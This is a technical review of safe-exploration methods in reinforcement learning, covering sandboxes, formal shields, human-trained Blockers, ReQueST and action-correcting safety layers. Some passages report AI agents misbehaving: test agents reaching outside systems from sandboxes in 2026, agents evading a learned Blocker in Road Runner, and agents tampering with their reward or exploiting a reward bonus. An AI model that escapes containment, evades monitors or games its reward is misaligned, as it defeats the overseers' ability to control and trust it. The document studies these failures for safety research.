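### Keeping exploration inside an enclosed environment

Another fixed limit is to confine the agent's actions to a simulator, where it can try anything without damaging real equipment. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cool a simulated data centre and report a 22% improvement over the simulator's built-in controller. The result applies to the simulated building, and errors in the simulator can carry over to a real one. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, so their agent had to learn on the real equipment.

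AI companies use a similar limit for language-model agents that write and run computer commands. Nobody could list every harmful command in advance, so developers train and test these agents in a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. The agents can explore broadly as long as the sandbox contains them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had accessed outside computer systems, and both companies then paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company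 was also responding to early signs that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI said many other training and testing jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. This is similar to the second check at Google's data centres, where the local control system can refuse an instruction that the learned system has approved. During training, an agent that earns more reward whenever it gets past such a monitor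 may learn to evade it, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid giving the model this incentive.

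## Blocking actions with a computed shield

The server room overheated even though every setting was within its limits, because fixed limits don't account for an action's consequences. A shield is a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a written rule and a model of the environment, which lets it account for consequences. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) took the idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, and adapted it to learning agents.

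### A car and a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. The car must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose it drives along a straight row of cells. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. The rule is that it must never go over the edge.

A car at speed 4 that brakes as hard as it can moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1, and then stands still. It therefore needs at least 6 cells in front of it. At speed *v* it needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, which equals v(v − 1)/2. If the car is at speed 3 with 9 cells left, its options are:

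| Action | New speed | Cells left after the move | Cells needed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 5 | 6 | Blocks |
| Keep speed | 3 | 6 | 3 | Allows |
| Brake | 2 | 7 | 1 | Allows |

If the car accelerated, it would still be five cells from the edge but could not stop in time. Even with full braking from then on, it would move 3 cells, then 2, reach the last cell at speed 2, and go over the edge on the next step. If the car instead keeps its speed for this step and the next, it will have 3 cells left, exactly the distance it needs to stop. After that, the shield allows only braking until the car stops.

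A computer can find these limits without the formula. It starts with every combination of speed and distance and deletes those from which every action leads immediately over the edge. Then it deletes those from which every action leads to a deleted combination, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. For speed 4, the first pass deletes distances below 3 cells, the second those below 5 and the third those below 6. Later passes delete nothing at that speed. The remaining combinations form the safe set, the states from which the car can obey the rule forever.

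### From a written rule to a game

Many safety rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). The main worked example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inlet valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds each time it moves. For closing, with one step a second, the rule is

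G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The shield then comes from four steps:

1. A program turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that remembers only what the rules depend on. For the valve, that is its position and how recently it moved. Any breach puts the automaton in an error state.
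2. Engineers supply an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment. In the tank, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The abstraction must be conservative, so it has to include everything the real environment can do, though it may include other things as well.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the automaton never enters the error state.
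4. The program deletes losing states, as in the car example. What remains is the winning region, where the agent can always avoid an error however the environment plays. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside this region.

The tank's game has 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may reopen. The abstraction leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent still has to learn this.

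Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Engineers would need a more precise model to allow more actions safely.

A coarse model can therefore make the shield block safe actions. Suppose the road may be icy, and the abstraction lets the car slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves. At speed 3, the car then needs 5 cells to stop instead of 3. With 8 cells left, the shield no longer allows the car to keep speed 3, because it might end up with only 4. The shield applies this limit even if the road is always dry.

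### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The car at speed 3 with 9 cells left can keep its speed or brake. The learning problem is still a Markov decision process, but with fewer actions, so an algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary problems also does so here. The agent must be able to observe the automaton's state, such as how long the valve has been open. Otherwise two situations could look identical to the agent but allow different actions.

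A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This works even with an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists. During training, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. If the car tries to accelerate and the shield makes it brake, the designer can penalise the attempt, so that the agent learns to avoid it without any violation. The designer can also credit the attempt with the reward that braking earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop trying. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

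An agent can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield picks the first safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones in the same step. For learning to converge, the shield must choose replacements by a fixed rule, because otherwise the agent's environment would keep changing.

The convergence argument shows only that a shield preserves any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already has. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields which only reject actions have no such guarantee with neural-network agents. It proposes a shield that uses noisy sensor readings to shift the policy's action probabilities towards safer actions. Because this shift is differentiable, the training algorithm can take it into account.

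### Results with an accurate model

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation:

| Simulation | Rules | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | No collisions; in one world, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Some negative returns | No negative returns, and mostly faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | Returns rose, but crashes continued to the end | No crashes, and faster learning |
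| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without a rescued diver | About the same return | About the same return, and no violations |
| Water tank | The tank and valve rules | Found the best policy | Found it much sooner |

In the grid world with bombs, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never matched the highest return that the other agents reached. In the second grid world, the only agent that found the best path had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrections. Shielded agents that proposed one action at a time or were penalized for corrections learned a worse path. The designer's choices about corrections therefore affect the return but not safety.

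These results are learning curves and do not include counts of the violations in unshielded runs. The speed-up is plausible because a shielded agent loses no time to crashes, but conditions in the grid worlds were favourable, since the abstraction matched the environment exactly.

### When no action is perfectly safe

In a warehouse where other robots move unpredictably, every route may carry some risk of a collision. A shield that demands certainty would then have no safe action to offer. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. For each action *a*, a program calculates p(a), the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes *a* and then behaves as safely as possible. If p* is the lowest of these chances, the shield allows *a* when

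δ · p(a) ≤ p*.

Here δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strict the shield is. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ is 1 and every action when δ is 0. Suppose three corridors carry risks of 1%, 1.5% and 4%. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 2% and blocks the third corridor. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. In a Pac-Man game and a simulated warehouse, shielded agents had fewer violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

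*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that could slip into lava in a small grid world. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents had only a few violations. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having violations throughout training.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, each with one route that carries a 1% risk and another that carries 2%. With δ at 0.5, Jansen and colleagues' shield allows the riskier route every time. A robot that always takes it has a total risk of about 18%, compared with under 10% for one that always takes the safer route.

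Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every policy within that limit unchanged. For example, a lift could take a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor offers one safe action and one fatal action, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one of the floors is within the limit. But the shield observes only the floor where the robot arrives. If it allows the fatal action on both floors, it also allows a policy that always takes that action. If it blocks the action on either floor, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

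A shield must therefore be based on an assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses the worst case and keeps total risk within the limit, but in their tests it allowed no more than a shield that requires safety to be certain. Their optimistic shield uses the best case, blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and gives a much weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues also built shields that start out strict and permit more as they process records of the agent's choices. These shields still guarantee that total risk stays within the limit and allow significantly more, but they may need a very large set of records.

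### Very large state spaces

Each moving object multiplies the number of states. Five robots on a dock of 100 squares have 100^5, or ten billion, possible arrangements, and a shield computed in advance has to cover them all.

One way to shrink the model is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man shield needs the positions of the player and the ghosts but not which pellets the player has eaten. Dropping such details made their models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. The researchers still had to learn how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes.

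*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2020) computes the shield while the agent is acting. The agent plays a two-player version of *Snake* and makes decisions only at junctions. While it travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each option at the next junction, so it analyses only situations that come up. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, whereas Jansen and colleagues' advance computation took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead on a map of similar size. With a 15-step look-ahead, the shielded agent had no collisions and won about 96% of games after training, compared with 54% without a shield.

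The shield protects the agent only for those 15 steps, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. In the cliff example, a three-step look-ahead would let the car accelerate to speed 4 with 5 cells left, because the car would not fall until the fourth step.

Checking every action also takes computing power. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured an overhead of 31 to 40 times in a simple navigation task, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of actions. The shield was still useful because, although their five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, a verification program found situations in which each of them would crash. They therefore proved in which situations an agent was safe without the shield and ran the shield only in the others. Such a proof applies to one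 fixed policy, and the policy keeps changing during learning, so this method mostly saves computation after training.

### A wrong model

Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the environment stays within the abstraction. If the environment leaves it, the agent wins their game whatever happens next. For example, a shield computed for a dry road allows the car to be at speed 3 with 3 cells left, because full braking will just stop it in time. If the road is icy and the car slides one extra cell on its first braking step, it reaches the last cell at speed 2, and the next step takes it past that cell.

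Engineers can learn the model from data instead of writing it by hand, but any statistical error in the single best estimate carries over to a shield based on it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows only behaviour that is safe under every model that fits the data, as Lu and colleagues' method for cooling does. This guarantees safety with high confidence during and after learning. In the paper's experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes broke the safety rule.

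A wrong assumption can also make the rules impossible to satisfy. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a mine with a water pump as an example. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

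Georgescu and colleagues' system pauses the agent when an event breaks an assumption. It then weakens the assumption to fit what happened and checks whether the rules are still achievable. If they aren't, it weakens the rules as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that the pump has to run only when there is no methane. The researchers trained agents while the assumption held and then tested them in a mine where it sometimes failed. The agent with the repairing shield always satisfied the revised rules, while an agent with a fixed shield never did. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the methods tested in Safety Gym, had met the rules in training but did so only about 1% of the time in this test.

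In a version of *Seaquest* where the submarine suddenly began to use oxygen twice as fast, the repaired shield still kept it from running out. The shield dropped the goal of reaching a diver only when that goal had become impossible. The agent's average score was 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but scored only about 20.

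The repair in the mine relaxed a rule meant to prevent flooding, and the success rate counts compliance with the relaxed rule. Someone responsible for a real mine might want to evacuate it instead. The system also reacts only after an assumption has failed, which would be too late for the car on the icy road.

### Rules that change or leave something out

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its list of forbidden places keeps changing. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the small square area that the robot can see into cells. Any cell may contain an obstacle, so even their coarsest grid, with 400 cells, has 2^400 possible arrangements, too many to compute a shield for each. They instead compute one shield per cell in advance, which takes between 3 and 19 minutes depending on the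 grid. As the robot moves, a program combines the shields for the obstacles in view by keeping only the actions that all of them allow, then deleting any states that lead to a dead end.

Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But the simulated robot acts every tenth of a second, so the slower updates would not keep up with a real robot of this kind.

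A new obstacle could also come into view too late for the robot to avoid it. The shield therefore treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, and it stays in use until a new shield covers the robot's position. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the obstacles don't move. The robot sometimes got stuck, because standing still satisfies a rule against collisions. The researchers tested the method on an already trained controller, so its effect on learning remains untested.

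Like the constraints on the cooling plants, these shields enforce only the rules someone has written. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of *Seaquest*, the rules covered oxygen and surfacing but not enemies, so an agent could obey them all and still lose its submarine in a collision. More computing power or a better model would not fix this, but a person watching the game could block a dangerous move without having written a rule against it.

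## Human judgement of danger, on real and predicted behaviour

People often recognise a danger that nobody has written a rule for. A person can block dangerous actions as the agent attempts them, or judge predictions of what it might do before it does anything. Nobody can watch an agent for millions of steps, so researchers train neural networks to imitate the person's judgements.

### Blocking catastrophic actions as they come

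Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between a learning agent and an Atari video game. The person checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that is catastrophic, meaning never acceptable, even at the start of training. The game then receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty for its proposal.

Two of the researchers watched the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react. A program recorded every screen, the action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. The researchers used these records to train the Blocker, a neural network that scores how likely an action is to be catastrophic. The Blocker then took over from them for another 12 to 24 hours at the game's normal speed.

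A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so the researchers wanted the Blocker to stop an action even at a fairly low score. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

The Blocker also needed something to put in place of a blocked action. Saunders and colleagues could have trained it to imitate the person's choice of replacement, but they used simpler rules:

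| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | None |
| *Space Invaders* | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
| *Road Runner* | The character loses a life on the first level | The agent has to choose again | About one per 10,000 frames |

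In *Road Runner*, the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had at least one action it could take. Jansen and colleagues' shield has the same feature. The drawback in both cases is that the safest available action may still be fatal.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. In *Pong*, moving up just before the paddle reaches the forbidden zone is enough. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the game, unlike a mentor who acts in the agent's place. By contrast, the decisive mistake behind a lost point in *Pong* may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to recognise the mistake when the agent made it.

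### Where the Blocker worked and where it failed

Without any oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Another agent, which received penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them, caused far fewer. Its catastrophe rate never seemed to settle at zero, even in *Pong* and *Road Runner*, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode.

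The *Pong* agent's attempts suggest why. Even after mastering the game, it attempted about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 episodes, all of which the Blocker stopped. The rate fell to 0.3 when the researchers froze its learning, and the attempts stopped when they also made it always pick the action it rated highest. While it was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agent kept forgetting that the action was bad, the same problem Ray and colleagues described in agents with no memory of old data. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place while the agent is learning.

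The same Blocker worked for other *Pong* agents, including one with a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone. An agent trained to enter the zone is a much harder test than one that mostly avoids it, so this result is good evidence that the Blocker had learned the rule.

*Road Runner* went worse because the agent could gain points from a catastrophe. If the character dies at the right moment on the first level, the agent repeats part of that level, where it scores more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character's pursuer. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed to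 recognise this position because it looks different from the others. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight.

The researchers then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Wrong human labels had therefore caused part of the problem. But an agent that gets more reward by getting past the Blocker will, in effect, search for its remaining mistakes, and a low error rate on ordinary test frames is a poor guide to how many the agent will find.

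### How the cost of watching grows

To train a Blocker, people have to watch until they have seen enough attempted catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where *t* is the time a person needs for each frame, ρ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 frames and 120 attempts, which gives about 4.4 hours. With the same *t* and N, the time grows in proportion to ρ:

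| Frames per attempted catastrophe | Watching time |
|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | About 110 days |

These are full 24-hour days. At eight hours a day, the last figure comes to about 330 working days to teach a network to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The rate in the last row is realistic, because after about 200,000 frames the *Pong* agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and tried to enter it roughly that rarely. If an agent already behaves well because of earlier training, people must watch it much longer to collect examples of bad behaviour.

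Penalties can also slow the collection of examples. In *Space Invaders*, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and never went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples at all three barriers would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a game but may be impossible with a real machine.

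Some dangers appear only late in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character can die by walking off a ledge, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human overseer would need a year or more to watch those frames. At the speed of their *Pong* overseer, it would take two and a half years.

A more reliable Blocker also needs more examples. Suppose a Blocker is tested on 120 new attempts and catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, because a Blocker with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. If the agent attempts one catastrophe per 100 episodes, a 2.5% miss rate would allow an average of one real catastrophe every 4,000 episodes. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 attempts,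 all of them caught.

Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, which would reduce ρ. They also suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in familiar places. But the program that calls the person back must never miss a new kind of danger, so it needs the same near-perfect reliability as the Blocker.

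### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Examples of danger need not be rare if a computer can generate them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, in which a person judges predicted behaviour before the agent acts for itself:

1. The researchers collect records of movement in the environment and use them to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
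2. The computer uses this model to generate sequences of hypothetical behaviour, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The computer uses them to choose new sequences, and the person continues labelling until satisfied with the networks' judgements.
4. Only then does the agent act in the real environment.

The computer chooses sequences with four separate aims:

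- **Uncertainty.** It looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree, so that the person's answer is likely to change their predictions. In a driving game, such sequences showed the car slowing down at the edge of the road.
- **High predicted reward.** It looks for behaviour that the networks rate highly, so that the person can correct them if they are wrong. In a navigation task, the early networks gave high ratings to an area far beyond the goal, until the labels showed that the area was only neutral.
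- **Low predicted reward.** It looks for behaviour that the networks rate as bad, which supplies examples of danger. The driving sequences showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could.
- **Novelty.** It looks for behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

For each aim, the computer searches for a sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J(τ) measures how well the sequence serves the aim, p(τ) is its probability under the dynamics model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. The person may see impossible or meaningless behaviour if λ is too low, or sequences too ordinary to teach the networks anything if it is too high.

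The networks estimate the probability of each label, and the agent turns these estimates into a reward. In the navigation task, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. Suppose the networks' average estimate for a step is 60% good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe. Its predicted reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.4, so the agent would choose to stand still on neutral ground instead. In the driving game, the values were 10, 0 and −1, which would give the same step a reward of 5.9. As with an ordinary penalty, the designer still decides how much each danger identified by the person matters.

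The agent plans like the cooling agent that Lazic and colleagues built and makes a new plan after every action. It looks 500 steps ahead in the navigation task and 50 in the driving game.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in the final test. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour rarely saw the trap in training, so they learned nothing about it and fell into it in about 75% of tests. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never fell in. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) also plots how often this agent reached the goal, which was mostly between 60% and 80%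 of tests, so it sometimes failed at the task even though it avoided the trap.

This task was easy for ReQueST. The researchers wrote the rule of movement into the program instead of having the program learn it from data. They also set λ to zero and let each question jump from the starting point to any position on the map, including the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour.

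The driving game was a better test, because the dynamics model had to learn from images. ReQueST's agent drove onto new stretches of road and avoided the grass better than the others. Performance fell most when the researchers removed the sequences with low predicted reward, which supports seeking out danger in imagined behaviour. They also found that the sequences had to be realistic in this game, because viewers could not make sense of the less realistic ones.

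### Contractors in a three-dimensional arena

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with paid contractors and a simulated arena seen in first person. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

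Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours, eight each, exploring the arena and trying not to fall. The dynamics model learned from the roughly 15,000 short runs they produced. Judging predicted behaviour took only ten more hours. Contractors drew a curve under each video clip instead of choosing labels. The curve was high when the agent was close to an apple and at its minimum as soon as the agent got too close to the edge. They judged 500 clips of random actions and then 200 that the computer had chosen for high or low predicted reward.

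An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. It lost 1 point for each fall, and with penalties of 5 or 10 points it failed to learn the task. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on arena size. All of the remaining falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the total close to zero.

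The safer agent was less capable. It ate two apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

In another version of the arena, the danger was that the agent could interfere with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching either block counted as a violation. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode and masked any further reward that apples gave. ReQueST's agent was the only one able to do the task, because its rewards came from the contractors' judgements. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, because the smaller arenas left little room to get around them.

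### Dangers that people overlook

Both approaches can fail because of human mistakes. Wrong labels weakened the *Road Runner* Blocker, and contractors in the 3D arena fell off an edge they knew about. Careful checking can reduce these errors. For example, Rahtz and colleagues found bad curves by looking for the ones their network fit worst.

A danger that looks harmless is harder to deal with. A person watching the car near the cliff might let it accelerate because the road ahead still looked clear, even though it could then no longer stop in time. A predicted clip can reveal this danger by showing the car going over the edge a few steps later, if the clip is long enough. The clips in the 3D arena covered less than a second of play. The network that learned from them also looked at one image at a time, so it could not have judged a danger that depends on speed.

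ReQueST works best when there are warning signs that a person can mark before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give an example without such signs, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. They also expect that future AI systems may find ways of tampering with their rewards that people cannot recognise. Longer clips or a slower game would not help an overseer who does not know what to look for.

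### Predictions that are wrong or unclear

An overseer who watches real behaviour at least sees what actually happens, whereas predicted clips can contain errors. In the 3D arena's predicted clips, apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. The dynamics model could place the blocks anywhere if they were out of view at the start, so the researchers started the agent where it would see them.

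Contractors had instructions to give a clip a neutral score of zero when it became too blurry to follow. That score is reasonable from someone who cannot tell what is happening, but it trains the network to treat an unclear prediction as no more dangerous than an empty stretch of floor. A pessimistic rule would score such clips as dangerous, but with so much blur, that might have made the agent too cautious to move.

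The agent also exploited a fault in the reward. Contractors had given higher scores the closer the agent was to an apple, so an agent that maximised those scores would have stood next to one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple. The agent sometimes earned this bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

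In principle, people could find such faults by watching the finished agent inside the dynamics model before letting it act, but Rahtz and colleagues' model was not accurate enough for this. They chose the reward network's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge a real project could not do. The low number of falls therefore depended partly on trials in the arena itself, where falls matter.

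### Data for the first model

Saunders and colleagues' method needs no data beforehand, but someone must watch the agent from its first move. ReQueST needs a dynamics model before it can be used to query a person. In the driving game, Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random driving, which may visit unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the harm done in collecting its data need not be repeated, but this defence is weak if even one accident is unacceptable.

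Recordings of careful people are safer, and Rahtz and colleagues tested whether they are enough to train safe agents. They removed every run that contained a violation, trained new dynamics models and had contractors judge new clips. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, so a dynamics model can be useful even if its training data contains no falls. The contractors already knew that the edge was dangerous and marked the area beside it.

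This source of data suits tasks that many people can do safely. Few people can fly a helicopter, and even they could not safely explore everything it might do. Aerobatics would need recordings of aerobatic manoeuvres, because ordinary flying shows little about how the helicopter behaves during those manoeuvres.

### Reducing the labour

In *Road Runner* and *Pong*, people judged single frames. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a method for collecting judgements on longer segments of behaviour. It reduces the number of questions by asking only about unfamiliar behaviour. The harder problem is working out which moment made a segment unsafe. The method handles this by giving each state the label of its segment and treating some of these labels as errors.

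More recent work on real robots reduces how often people have to take control. In one widely used system, HIL-SERL, an operator watches a robot arm learn and steers it whenever it goes wrong. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added a network that predicts whether the arm is making progress. When progress stalls, a second network steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier run. Across five tasks, such as inserting a memory chip and folding a towel, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The average success rate over 20 trials per task rose from 81% to 88%.

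Four months later, members of the same group described a system that learns during training when to let the learning policy control the arm, when to guide the arm back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a programmed routine (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *UniIntervene++*). It regularly lets the policy work alone for a while, so that the system can help less as the policy improves. On a slightly different set of five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL and 18.84% for the group's earlier system. The success rate was 89.67%, six points higher than either.

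These reductions in human effort come mainly from helping a robot that is stuck. Deng and colleagues argue that most human effort in such training goes into correcting behaviour that is harmless but makes no progress. A system that detects lack of progress may not detect a robot moving quickly towards an accident, and Lin and colleagues still rely on a person to take over in an emergency. The percentages also count only the steps on which someone steers. If an arm trains for ten hours and needs help on 0.77% of its steps, a person steers it for less than five minutes but may have to watch for all ten hours.

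## Correcting actions by short-range prediction

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker could only allow or refuse an action, which suits a game with a few buttons. But a motor's speed can take any value in a range, and an action that is slightly too strong may only need weakening. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a safety filter that makes this kind of adjustment. The filter predicts how a proposed action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, one step later. If the prediction violates the limit, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back to the limit.

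### The smallest sufficient correction

Dalal and colleagues call the measured quantity a safety signal and the filter a safety layer, because it sits on top of the policy's neural network. They don't try to predict the whole next state. For each signal, a small network looks at the current state and estimates how much the signal will rise for each unit of each control. The prediction is then

next signal ≈ c + g · a,

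where c is the present signal, a is the list of control values and g is the list of estimated sensitivities. The product g · a multiplies each control by its sensitivity and adds up the results. The network learns from records of single steps, each containing a state, an action and the next state. Any controller can have produced these records, even a mixture of people and old software that nobody could describe mathematically.

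Suppose the policy proposes action u and the signal's limit is C. The layer has to find the action a that

minimises ½‖a − u‖² subject to c + g · a ≤ C.

If u already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the best action puts the prediction exactly on the limit, since going any lower would change the action more than necessary. The shortest route there runs directly against g, the direction in which the prediction falls fastest, so the answer has the form a = u − λg. Putting this into c + g · a = C gives

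λ = (c + g · u − C) / (g · g).

When this value is negative, the proposed action was safe and λ is zero. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in the Lagrangian methods, but the layer recalculates it at every step.

In a simple example, the signal is 0.8, its limit is 1.0, and there is one control with a sensitivity of 0.5. The policy proposes an action of 1.0, so the predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. The multiplier is 0.3 / 0.5² = 1.2, and the corrected action is 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The new prediction is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which equals the limit.

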